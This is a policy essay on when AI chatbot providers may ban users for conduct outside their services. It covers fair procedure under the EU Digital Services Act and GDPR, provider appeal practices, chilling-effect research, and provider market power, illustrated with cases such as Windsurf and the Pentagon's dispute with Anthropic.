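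Jokes and satire can mislead even a court. In 2010 Paul Chambers was annoyed that snow had closed an English airport and joked on Twitter about blowing it "sky high". Magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message, and the High Court quashed the conviction in 2012. A provider that relied on convictions would have treated him as dangerous for two years.

But reviewers who assume that people are joking will make the opposite mistake. Pupils who hear about a school attack in advance mostly underestimate the threat, and sometimes take it for a joke, according to *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases*. Jokes may also be less common than they seem among threats that adults take seriously enough to investigate. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined 77 adolescents who had threatened a school massacre. Three were joking,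 while 14 clearly intended to carry out the threat and 20 had made preparations. Most of the others had thought about an attack without clearly intending one. Doctors had referred all 77 for psychiatric evaluation, according to *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, and obvious jokes had probably dropped out by then, so these results don't describe threats in general.

Old conduct can mislead even when the record is accurate, because the person may have changed. A study cited by Ogonah and colleagues found that even people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals commit new violent offences at a rate of only about 4% a year. The criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura found in 2009 that the risk of another arrest falls steadily for people who stay out of trouble. Among 18-year-olds arrested in New York in 1980, it fell to the level of the general population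 after about eight years for robbery and about four years for burglary and aggravated assault. A provider that treated a robbery conviction from 15 years ago like a recent one would be wrong about nearly everyone it excluded. It would need more recent evidence to justify a ban, except perhaps for offences such as trying to make a nerve agent, where even a small remaining risk could pass the threshold.

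## What a fair procedure would require

If a provider confuses a user with a defendant of the same name, the user can probably correct the mistake in one email, but only if they know why their account was closed. A fair procedure gives the provider information it can't get elsewhere. It also shows some respect for the people the provider excludes, including those it is right to exclude.

The US Constitution requires governments to give people due process before taking away their life, liberty or property. That requirement doesn't bind OpenAI, but the moral case for due process applies to any organisation that can withdraw something people rely on. A company should publish its rules before applying them, tell users what it has decided and why, and let them respond. Someone who took no part in the decision should consider the response. The penalty should be proportionate to the danger and have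 an end date, or at least a date when the user can ask for access again.

How much procedure a user deserves depends on the circumstances. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how much extra procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the burden it would place on the government. By that test, a provider can close 10,000 fake accounts belonging to a spam operation with very little procedure. It owes much more to someone it excludes for conduct outside its services, because its evidence is worse and the user often knows facts that would correct its mistakes.

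### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires some services to meet much of this standard. The table summarises the main articles, mostly from the final text published by the Council of the EU.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Explain moderation rules in plain language and enforce them objectively and proportionately |
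| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users | Give reasons for a suspension or ban, including the facts behind it, and explain how to challenge it |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the decision to software alone |
| 21 | Online platforms | Engage in good faith with an independent settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide and can't bind either side |
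| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period |

Mondaq's *Legal steps for suspending user accounts on online platforms* adds that a platform must assess each suspension individually, considering how serious and frequent the violations were and whether the user acted in good faith. If a user wins before a settlement body, the platform pays the body's fees. Users pay little or nothing, and can still go to court, as Ireland's media regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?*

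Lawyers disagree about which of these duties a chatbot company has. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) discuss an argument by Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot is not a hosting service, because the model, rather than the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users write the prompts, which the company stores so that a conversation can continue. They also think ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because users can publish custom versions of it, called GPTs, for anyone to find. On their reading, private conversations don't make ChatGPT a platform, because they don't reach the public.

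The EU has so far classified only part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the status of the chat function is still undecided.

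This designation does little for a banned user, because articles 20 and 21 cover platforms and not search engines, however large. OpenAI accepts some duties anyway. In its DSA report for 2025, which covers ChatGPT, its search function and GPTs, OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under article 20, but it doesn't specify which. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the DSA covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai. It also reports that its European audience is well below the 45 million users at which the extra duties begin, but articles 17 and 20 apply to much smaller services too.

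The DSA has a more serious gap for people banned over outside conduct. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a company restricts someone because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks its terms. That covers a request for malware but not a stalking charge, since A never gave the provider the charge sheet. A's lawyer could cite article 17's requirement to give reasons "regardless of why or how" the company imposed the restriction. But that phrase appears in a sentence about when the duty begins, and the article's previous paragraph limits the duty to restrictions based on the user's information. A may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than someone banned for a chat, despite having a greater need for one.

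Victims have a similar difficulty. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content, and article 20 lets them complain if a platform does nothing. But the report should give the content's exact location, and a victim can't link to a private conversation she has never seen.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more promising for A because it applies whatever the reason for the ban. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

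A company can't satisfy the rule just by having an employee click "approve". In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. In the *SCHUFA* case the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sent its rivals automated risk scores might share responsibility for bans based on them.

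The Uber drivers had lost their income. Courts might not think losing a chatbot affects a casual user nearly as much, though a programmer who uses one all day for work would have a better case.

### American state law

American users have fewer rights, and the state laws that mention account bans mostly concern social media. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social networks to explain why they removed content and to decide appeals within 14 business days. It covers sites where users communicate with each other, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

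Florida's law of the same year has a much broader definition, which could include a large chatbot service. The law requires a company to explain a ban and give the user 60 days to retrieve their data. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the disputes over both laws back to lower courts because those courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered.

In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its list of approved physicians. California's Supreme Court held that a private company must follow a fair procedure if it has enough power to seriously impair people's ability to practise their profession. A single chatbot company rarely has that much power. A programmer banned by several providers at once would have a stronger argument, especially since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

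### The Santa Clara Principles

Companies can also promise more than the law requires. Academics and civil liberties groups published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 as a voluntary standard for content moderation, and a larger coalition expanded them in 2021.

Under the Principles, a notice should identify the offending content and the rule it broke, and explain how the company detected it. The user should be able to read the notice even after losing the account. On appeal, someone not involved in the first decision should review the case, consider any new information and explain the result. Companies should also publish figures on suspensions and appeals.

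The original version also recommends that companies not reveal which individual reported a user. This causes little unfairness when the dispute is about a public post, because the user can defend the post without knowing who complained. A user would find it much harder to answer an anonymous account of something that happened in a car park.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI describes its practice in its European terms and on two support pages, and Anthropic mostly on one.

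| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "May" give details and reasons | Warns some users before a ban |
| Appeal | A link in the email, or an online form | A form that users reach by logging in to the banned account |
| Who decides | "Our team" | The Safeguards team |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None |
| Data | In Europe, usually tries to give notice so that users can export it | Banned users can export it, sometimes with restrictions |

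OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let it skip the advance notice if it reasonably believes continued access would cause damage, an exception that would probably cover most bans for dangerousness. Neither company promises that a new person will hear the appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the Safeguards team also designs the systems that detect violations, so the same team enforces the rules and reviews its own mistakes.

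Both appeal systems are designed for disputes about how someone used the account. OpenAI asks for context about the user's activity and, if someone may have stolen the account, for the dates and any unauthorised charges. These questions could help a hacking victim, but they wouldn't help A work out what to answer. Anthropic doesn't mention outside conduct among its reasons for a ban.

Some banned users describe a much less helpful process. What follows is their side only, and a scammer could write the same complaints.

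No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began after Anthropic banned the founder's father, who paid for Anthropic's Max plan. The campaign says the ban notice mentioned suspicious signals but no particular act. He appealed and sent several more emails over three or four weeks. Anthropic then refused to reinstate him because of "a violation of our Usage Policy", without naming the violation. The campaign also says he could not export his conversations. That conflicts with Anthropic's current support page, unless Anthropic had restricted his export or introduced the feature later.

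Customers on OpenAI's forum make similar complaints. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026), a developer in Kazakhstan reports that OpenAI rejected an appeal in less than a day, cited no specific violation and refused to consider a second appeal. *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025) quotes a notice that mentions only "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies". In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a user describes losing ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and years of stored conversations all at once after a notice about a company account.

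*Account Deactivated* contains the most worrying complaint. OpenAI banned the user on June 5, 2026, the day it wrongly suspended a number of people, and the user reports that an automated reply rejected the appeal. OpenAI's support account confirmed on the forum that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. If this user's account was one of them, the appeal system upheld a ban that OpenAI knew was a mistake.

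### Evidence the user can't see

Giving better reasons would resolve many of these complaints, but that is harder when the information comes from a victim. If a provider shows A the screenshots it received, A may learn who sent them, that she is still collecting evidence, or what her new phone number is, and might retaliate. But if the provider tells A only that it has received "credible information", an innocent person has no specific claim to rebut.

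One compromise is to give the user a summary of the evidence. Article 17 of the DSA roughly does this. It requires a hosting service to state the facts it relied on, but the service should name the person who reported them only where "strictly necessary". In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that when the British government restricts terrorism suspects on secret evidence, the suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions. Telling a user "you sent threatening messages from three false profiles in March" would meet that test, but telling them only "you pose a risk to others" would not.

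Summaries protect a source poorly when only one person could have known the facts. "You waited outside a former partner's gym" identifies the source as clearly as her name would. But A's case is easier, because A probably already knows from the charging document who the alleged victim is and what she says happened. A provider should rely on evidence the user already has whenever it can, and withhold only the fact that she contacted the company and anything that would help A find her.

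In Europe, A could also use the GDPR to ask where the provider got its information. Because the GDPR also protects other people's rights, the provider could resist handing over the report, but it still shouldn't promise a victim absolute secrecy.

An independent reviewer could see all the evidence and test it on the user's behalf. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to do this. They can argue that secret evidence is weak, but usually can't discuss it with the suspect after seeing it, so they may never learn, for example, that he was abroad on the day in question. A reviewer would therefore work better alongside a summary than in place of one. The DSA's conditions for settlement bodies would suit such a reviewer, who should know the field, be financially independent of the company and be paid the same whoever wins.

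A provider can also suspend first and hear the user soon afterwards. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university suspended a campus police officer without pay after his arrest on a drug charge. Prosecutors dropped the charges within days, but the university kept him suspended. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the suspension, though he was entitled to a prompt one afterwards. It reasoned partly that an independent body had charged him, which made a baseless suspension less likely.

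Of these methods, only an interim suspension protects a victim during the investigation. But the company might never hold the hearing, so the suspension should end automatically if the company misses its deadline.

### A's case from report to decision

The procedure below combines the three methods. It assumes the provider follows the narrow rule, which requires a published list of offences, reliable evidence and a specific link to the service. The interim suspension lasts 21 days, about as long as a temporary restraining order usually lasts in California before a hearing.

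| Step | Deadline | What the provider must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | Day 2 | A specific allegation of a listed offence, with some evidence |
| Check it | Day 7 | Near certainty that the account is A's, and that the documents are genuine |
| Suspend temporarily | Day 7 | Reasonable grounds to think A may seek the model's help with similar conduct |
| Receive A's answer | Day 21 | Nothing new, and A doesn't have to prove innocence |
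| Decide | Day 28 | That A more likely than not did it, and that the risk of misuse justifies the penalty |
| Hear an outside appeal | 30 days after A appeals | The same again, to an independent reviewer |

Suppose the alleged victim's lawyer sends the provider some screenshots and the charging document, in which prosecutors allege that A created false profiles and used them to send hundreds of threatening messages. The provider confirms by day 2 that it has received the report. If anyone's life seems to be in danger, it contacts the police immediately. Article 18 of the DSA already requires hosting services in Europe to do this when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

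By day 7, staff have found the charge in the court's records and matched A's date of birth and email address to the account. They search A's chats for the victim's name and the false profiles, and find nothing. But a chatbot could make the alleged method much faster, so two staff members approve a temporary suspension.

The provider warns the victim's lawyer before it notifies A, in case A reacts badly. The notice cites the charge, describes the alleged messages and explains why the provider thinks the model could help A send more messages like them. It also gives the suspension's end date and tells A how to respond and export data. If anything important appears only in the screenshots, the provider puts it in a summary that the victim has approved. If she refuses, the provider can't use that information against A in the final decision.

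A has 14 days to reply, but A's defence lawyer will probably advise saying nothing about the charge, because prosecutors could obtain the answer. The provider shouldn't treat silence as an admission. A can still safely show that the account belongs to someone else, or explain that A would lose a job without it.

A reviewer who has not worked on the case decides by day 28. The reviewer must judge separately whether A did what prosecutors allege and whether A is likely to misuse the model. Suppose the reviewer thinks it 70% likely that A sent the messages, and that someone who did so would have a 20% chance of using the model to send more. Ignoring the small chance that A is innocent and would misuse the model anyway, the risk of misuse is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. If cutting A off would prevent only 1% of the threatened harm, the thresholds calculated earlier are 9% for a suspension and 50% for a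 ban. Since 14% falls between them, the reviewer should suspend A but not ban them.

The suspension might last 90 days, with one renewal if a fresh review supports it. After that, A gets the account back under closer monitoring, unless a court has convicted A or issued a protective order after hearing both sides. Without such a limit, a provider could keep renewing the suspension until a trial a year away, which would amount to a ban. But with the limit, the suspension may end before the trial begins, and the victim would lose whatever protection it gave her.

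The court case may end sooner. If a jury acquits A, the provider should normally restore the account within two days. If a judge dismisses the charge because of delay, a reviewer has a week to reconsider the remaining evidence. A conviction could justify a longer exclusion, but A should be able to apply for readmission after a fixed period, such as two years.

Either side can appeal to the independent reviewer, who sees the whole file. Settlement bodies under the DSA can't bind a platform, but this reviewer's decision should bind the provider, which could otherwise ignore the only person in the process who doesn't work for it. The victim needs a right of appeal too. Jane Doe received one encouraging reply from OpenAI and says she heard nothing after that.

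A large company such as OpenAI could afford this procedure. In the earlier example, reviewers flag 6,700 of 100,000 reports a year. If the first check takes an hour and a full case takes another ten, the work comes to 167,000 hours a year, or about 93 full-time staff. A small company that rents out open-weight models could not afford that many, and would need to share reviewers with other companies or accept far fewer cases.

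## Whether lawful users would hold back

Fair procedures help people a provider has accused, but not people who avoid saying or asking anything that might attract an accusation. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or inquiry because they fear a penalty or think someone is watching. A stalker who stops sending threats for fear of losing a ChatGPT account is not an example, because threats are unlawful and the rule exists to stop them.

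### Two ways to hold back

Users might ask the model less. A novelist might avoid asking how a poison works, or a teenager might not mention violent thoughts. Any monitoring can cause this, even under a use-only rule, because the provider still reads the chats its software flags.

People might also say or do less elsewhere for fear of losing access to the model. A student might delete an angry post or stay away from a protest where police often make arrests. Only rules about outside conduct can have this effect, since under a use-only rule a provider can't close an account over anything that happens at a protest.

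Suppose a person thinks an act has a chance *q* of losing them access to the model. If they would lose *L* and the act is worth *b* to them, they hold back when *q* × *L* is greater than *b*. For example, a programmer might think going to a protest carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing access to a model worth $5,000 in work. The expected loss is $5, which a committed activist will ignore but a mildly curious person may not. If providers honoured each other's bans and the loss rose to $50,000, the expected loss would be $50. A vague rule leads more people to hold back because they have to guess *q*, and some will guess far too high.

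Even a weak effect could reach many people. In the earlier example of a provider with 1 billion users, reviewers working from reports wrongly flagged 4,900 users. If the rule led only 0.1% of users to hold back, that would be 1 million people, or about 200 for each one wrongly flagged. But most of these people would lose much less than an account.

### What people read after the Snowden disclosures

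In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively the government monitored the internet. Millions of people learned at about the same time that someone might be watching them, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a keyword list in a Department of Homeland Security document. Average views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million a month before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

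Penney then fitted trend lines to the two periods, leaving out the article on Hamas because its traffic had soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles dropped immediately by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and then fell by about 26,000 a month.

Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month, which accounts for some of the immediate drop and leaves roughly 10 percentage points. Traffic to articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, did not change significantly. Traffic to articles on domestic security agencies fell by about 19% in one version of the analysis. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last, the fall was only 7% and not statistically significant. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised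 interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look bigger.

Penney couldn't tell which countries the readers were in or whether they had found the same information on another site. Penney also asked a separate group how likely they would be to avoid these topics if the government were monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, though people may not predict their own behavior accurately.

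Google searches changed less. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then examined Google Trends data on those terms in eleven countries. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", noting that searches likely to interest the government had decreased slightly in the United States but not elsewhere.

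*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), a later version of the paper, did find an effect across countries. Users were less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney puts the fall at 5%. The two versions differ on where the fall happened, which is a reason not to rely heavily on such a small effect. Google Trends reports relative search volume rather than the number of people searching, so it can't show whether many people held back a little or a few stopped altogether.

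### Voicing an unpopular opinion

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism researcher, came closer to testing whether people keep their opinions to themselves. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes her experiment, in which 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq. Most participants supported or tolerated government surveillance, and they were less willing to speak out when they believed most people disagreed with them. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (Schneier, 2016), the effect of other people's opinions depended on both knowing about surveillance and accepting it as necessary.

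The people who held back were not the ones most opposed to surveillance. If the same is true of chatbots, users' approval of a rule would not show that it was harmless. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about one invented post, and 255 participants is a small sample to divide by attitude to surveillance and perceived majority opinion.

Daoust-Braun et al. (2026) explain that people who notice companies or governments collecting their data may feel watched, expect uncertain bad consequences, and then limit what they say. They add that the measured effects tend to be small. *How need- and norm-based motives for digital communication mitigate the chilling effects* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports preliminary results that fit this account. People who noticed more data collection, or expected worse consequences, held back more, and having strong reasons to communicate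 didn't weaken the association. These are correlations, so it may be that naturally cautious people both notice more data collection and say less.

All of these studies concern people who thought someone was watching the activity in question. A rule about outside conduct would instead penalize people on one service for something they said or did elsewhere, and none of the studies tested that.

### What people tell chatbots

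No published study seems to have measured whether people ask chatbots fewer questions after learning about monitoring, identity checks or reports to the police. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. This is plausible, but Christakis does not measure it.

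Surveys offer indirect evidence. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 79% of American adults who don't use chatbots said one reason was concern about how their personal information will be used, and 54% called it a major reason. Some of them may be worried about advertising or data leaks, and a larger share of non-users (83%) said they weren't interested. Pew's figures can't show how many people stay away because they fear being reported or banned.

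People who do use chatbots seem to confide in them despite their worries. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated their chats as sensitive, but users' behaviour often didn't match their concern. The women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health and sometimes preferred them to doctors.

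Users may be this open partly because they don't know who can read their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August 2026, a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. CyberInsider reported that only 25% of respondents knew that courts or police might obtain the records. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such findings. But if the figures are roughly right, today's openness is weak evidence that people would stay open once a provider publicised a rule about their conduct outside its service.

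### Who would hold back most

People in mental distress may lose the most. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% said they turned to it partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's. If telling a chatbot carries the same risk, such people lose a place to talk, and 16.3% of the sample had no other support.

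Survey participants also ranked six possible answers to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred answers that offered crisis resources or a human contact. People with two or more signs of serious risk had almost no preference for those answers over ones that continued the conversation. The people a provider most wants to help may therefore be the quickest to stop confiding in it. However, everyone in the survey already used AI, so the results don't cover people whom fear had kept away.

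A ban for outside conduct would also make some people afraid to seek help. Someone might avoid calling the police during a breakdown, or asking a court for help with a violent partner who could make counter-accusations, because a record might reach the provider. The narrow rule would not count a mental health emergency as an offence, but a frightened person may not know that.

Security researchers worry that their work could be held against them. They keep samples of malware, publish flaws in other people's software and sometimes receive legal threats from the companies that made it. Many also depend on AI models for their work, so *L* is large. If they thought a complaint from a software company could lose them their accounts, some would report fewer flaws, and the public would be less safe.

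Journalists need to talk to criminals and extremists, and a crude search for suspicious associations could make a reporter look like one of them. Activists have to worry about arrests. Prosecutors may charge a protester with a serious crime and drop the charge a month later, but a provider that suspends people over charges would already have punished that person for protesting. C, who posts extremist material, might delete posts that the narrow rule would have ignored. The same fear would affect people with other unpopular views, including views held by some readers who would be glad to see C's posts disappear.

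People under hostile governments face the clearest danger, because their governments can create the evidence against them. If a court convicts a dissident of terrorism for criticising the president, the record looks much like that of a genuine terrorism conviction. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warned in 2026 that AI developers could spread illegitimate restrictions on speech around the world. The board was concerned with what models say, but a provider that accepted every foreign conviction would spread such restrictions more directly. Providers should therefore examine what the person did and whether the trial was fair.

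### The reply from a short list

Supporters of acting on outside evidence can answer that these fears mostly apply to a bad rule. If a provider publishes a short list of grave offences, such as planning a bombing, and promises to ignore everything else, a protester or a blogger has little to worry about, because taking part in public life doesn't require committing any of them.

People seem willing to accept narrow exceptions to their privacy from companies they distrust. In a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian news site, 77% supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, though nearly all respondents had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy (El Shennawy, 2026). The subscribers may not resemble other Canadians, and they were judging reports to the authorities rather than bans. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms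 (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, opposes the proposals that followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that they risk bringing people's private use of AI under state surveillance.

The reply depends on the provider being specific, and providers have not been specific about when they report users to the police. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies. None disclosed its factual thresholds for contacting the police, or whether it tells the user afterwards. Cheon and colleagues want such referrals to be a narrow exception that companies disclose in advance, which is close to what the short list promises for bans.

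A list would also reassure few people if the same contract let the provider end access for any reason. The provider would have to give up its power to end access over outside conduct, or at least limit that power to listed offences. Even then, most users will never read the list. They will learn about the rule from news reports of bans, and one story about a wrongly banned journalist could frighten people the rule would never affect.

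Supporters also reply that harassment itself silences people. Someone in Jane Doe's position may close her social media accounts, avoid public events and stop applying for jobs that would put her name online. Penney, who found the fall in Wikipedia traffic, and the law professor Danielle Citron have argued that laws against online harassment can encourage victims to speak. A rule that restrains harassers could therefore increase lawful speech overall.

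How much a ban would help victims speak freely depends on how much harm it prevents. If cutting off a stalker prevents only 1% of the harm, as in the earlier illustration, the victim is barely freer to speak. She may also fear the rule herself, since her abuser can report her too. Supporters are right that a use-only rule doesn't protect everyone's speech, but they still have to show that a ban would let victims speak more freely.

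### What evidence would decide

Researchers could test the short list by randomly assigning users to be told one of three rules: the provider judges only how people use its service, it acts on a short list of grave offences, or it may act on any conduct it considers harmful. They would then track what people post, which events they attend and what they ask the model. Much of the critics' objection would fail if people told about the short list behaved like those told about the use-only rule. If they instead behaved like those told about the broad rule, the short list would not be keeping lawful users from holding back.

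Such a study is feasible. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) ran a long-term field experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, showing them accounts of data surveillance and measuring whether they then held back from legitimate communication. A study of chatbot bans, however, would have to recruit the most exposed groups, such as activists and security researchers, separately. If these two groups make up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 827 would contain about eight of them, and even a large effect on those eight would barely change the average.

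Providers could also announce a rule several months earlier in some countries than in others and compare how often users in each group ask about sensitive but lawful subjects. This would provide the control group Penney lacked, and providers would need to publish only totals. But they could not tell from their logs whether anyone had stayed away from a protest.

The same studies should follow victims. Researchers could ask people who report harassment how freely they speak and go out, then ask again after the provider decides whether to ban the person they reported. The comparison would need care, because providers will tend to ban the worst harassers, whose victims may still be afraid long afterwards.

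## How much power the rules would give a few companies

A person's fear of losing access depends partly on who else would serve them. Few people would worry about a café owner's power to bar customers, who can buy coffee next door, but a household cut off by the only electricity company in town is in serious trouble. Exclusion by a private company becomes a public concern when there are few suppliers, people depend on what they sell, the substitutes are poor, and the suppliers tend to exclude the same people.

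Suppose a programmer gets $5,000 a year of value from the best model, $4,500 from either of two rivals and $3,000 from an open-weight model. A ban by the best provider costs the programmer $500. If all three companies ban the programmer, the loss is $2,000, so the rivals protect the programmer only as long as they decide independently.

Few companies supply frontier models. At the end of 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. But these shares change quickly. The same firm estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had half the market and Anthropic had 12%.

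Dependence is harder to measure. Gallup found in late 2025 that about 12% of American employees used AI at work every day, but that figure counts both people who could manage without it, such as someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, and people who couldn't, such as a programmer whose employer has built its whole process around one model. A personal ban could also apply at work, because Anthropic forbids customers to give a banned person access through another account. Read literally, the rule could put an employer in breach for letting a banned employee use the company's subscription.

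### Three customers that lost access

Windsurf made a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold Windsurf directly. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). (Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf the following month.)

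Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of misusing Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Both reasons may be true, since a supplier without enough capacity for every customer will probably turn away a competitor first. But Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, and stood to gain from Windsurf's difficulties.

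Neither company mentioned a formal way for Windsurf to appeal. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. By July 16, after OpenAI's purchase had fallen through, Windsurf's paid users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, apparently because Windsurf had changed owners.

Chinese-owned companies can't expect such a quick solution. When Anthropic excluded them in September 2025, it announced no transition period or appeal process, and a company could presumably qualify again only by changing its owners. The rule also covers buying Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

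Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive put the cost of the block in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A company is unlikely to give up that much revenue unless it takes the security risk seriously. But Anthropic also objected that these firms could use its models to "compete globally" with American technology companies. That is a matter of trade policy, which governments normally decide.

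In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate the report, and they found evidence for parts of it. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used for this work, saying it does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

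Microsoft told Israeli officials a few days before it told the public, but press coverage had alerted the unit much earlier. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data within days of the first article. Microsoft published no appeal procedure, and it kept supplying other services to the Israeli military.

The unit's alleged misconduct took place on Microsoft's own service, so even a strict use-only rule would have covered it. That makes the case a poor precedent for banning A over a stalking charge. However, Microsoft needed outside evidence because it does not read this kind of customer's data, which shows that a provider sometimes has to rely on newspaper reporting to learn how a customer uses its products.

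All three customers had money, lawyers and other suppliers. A freelance programmer would have fewer resources and, judging by these cases, no better procedure.

### When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, punished Anthropic for refusing to change its rules. The department was a customer that had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

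Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential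 to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth had in effect announced a rule about military contractors' outside conduct, which applied even if that conduct had no link to their military work. A firm that made boots for the army could have lost its contract because its accountants used Claude. The Justice Department later described the formal designation much more narrowly, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

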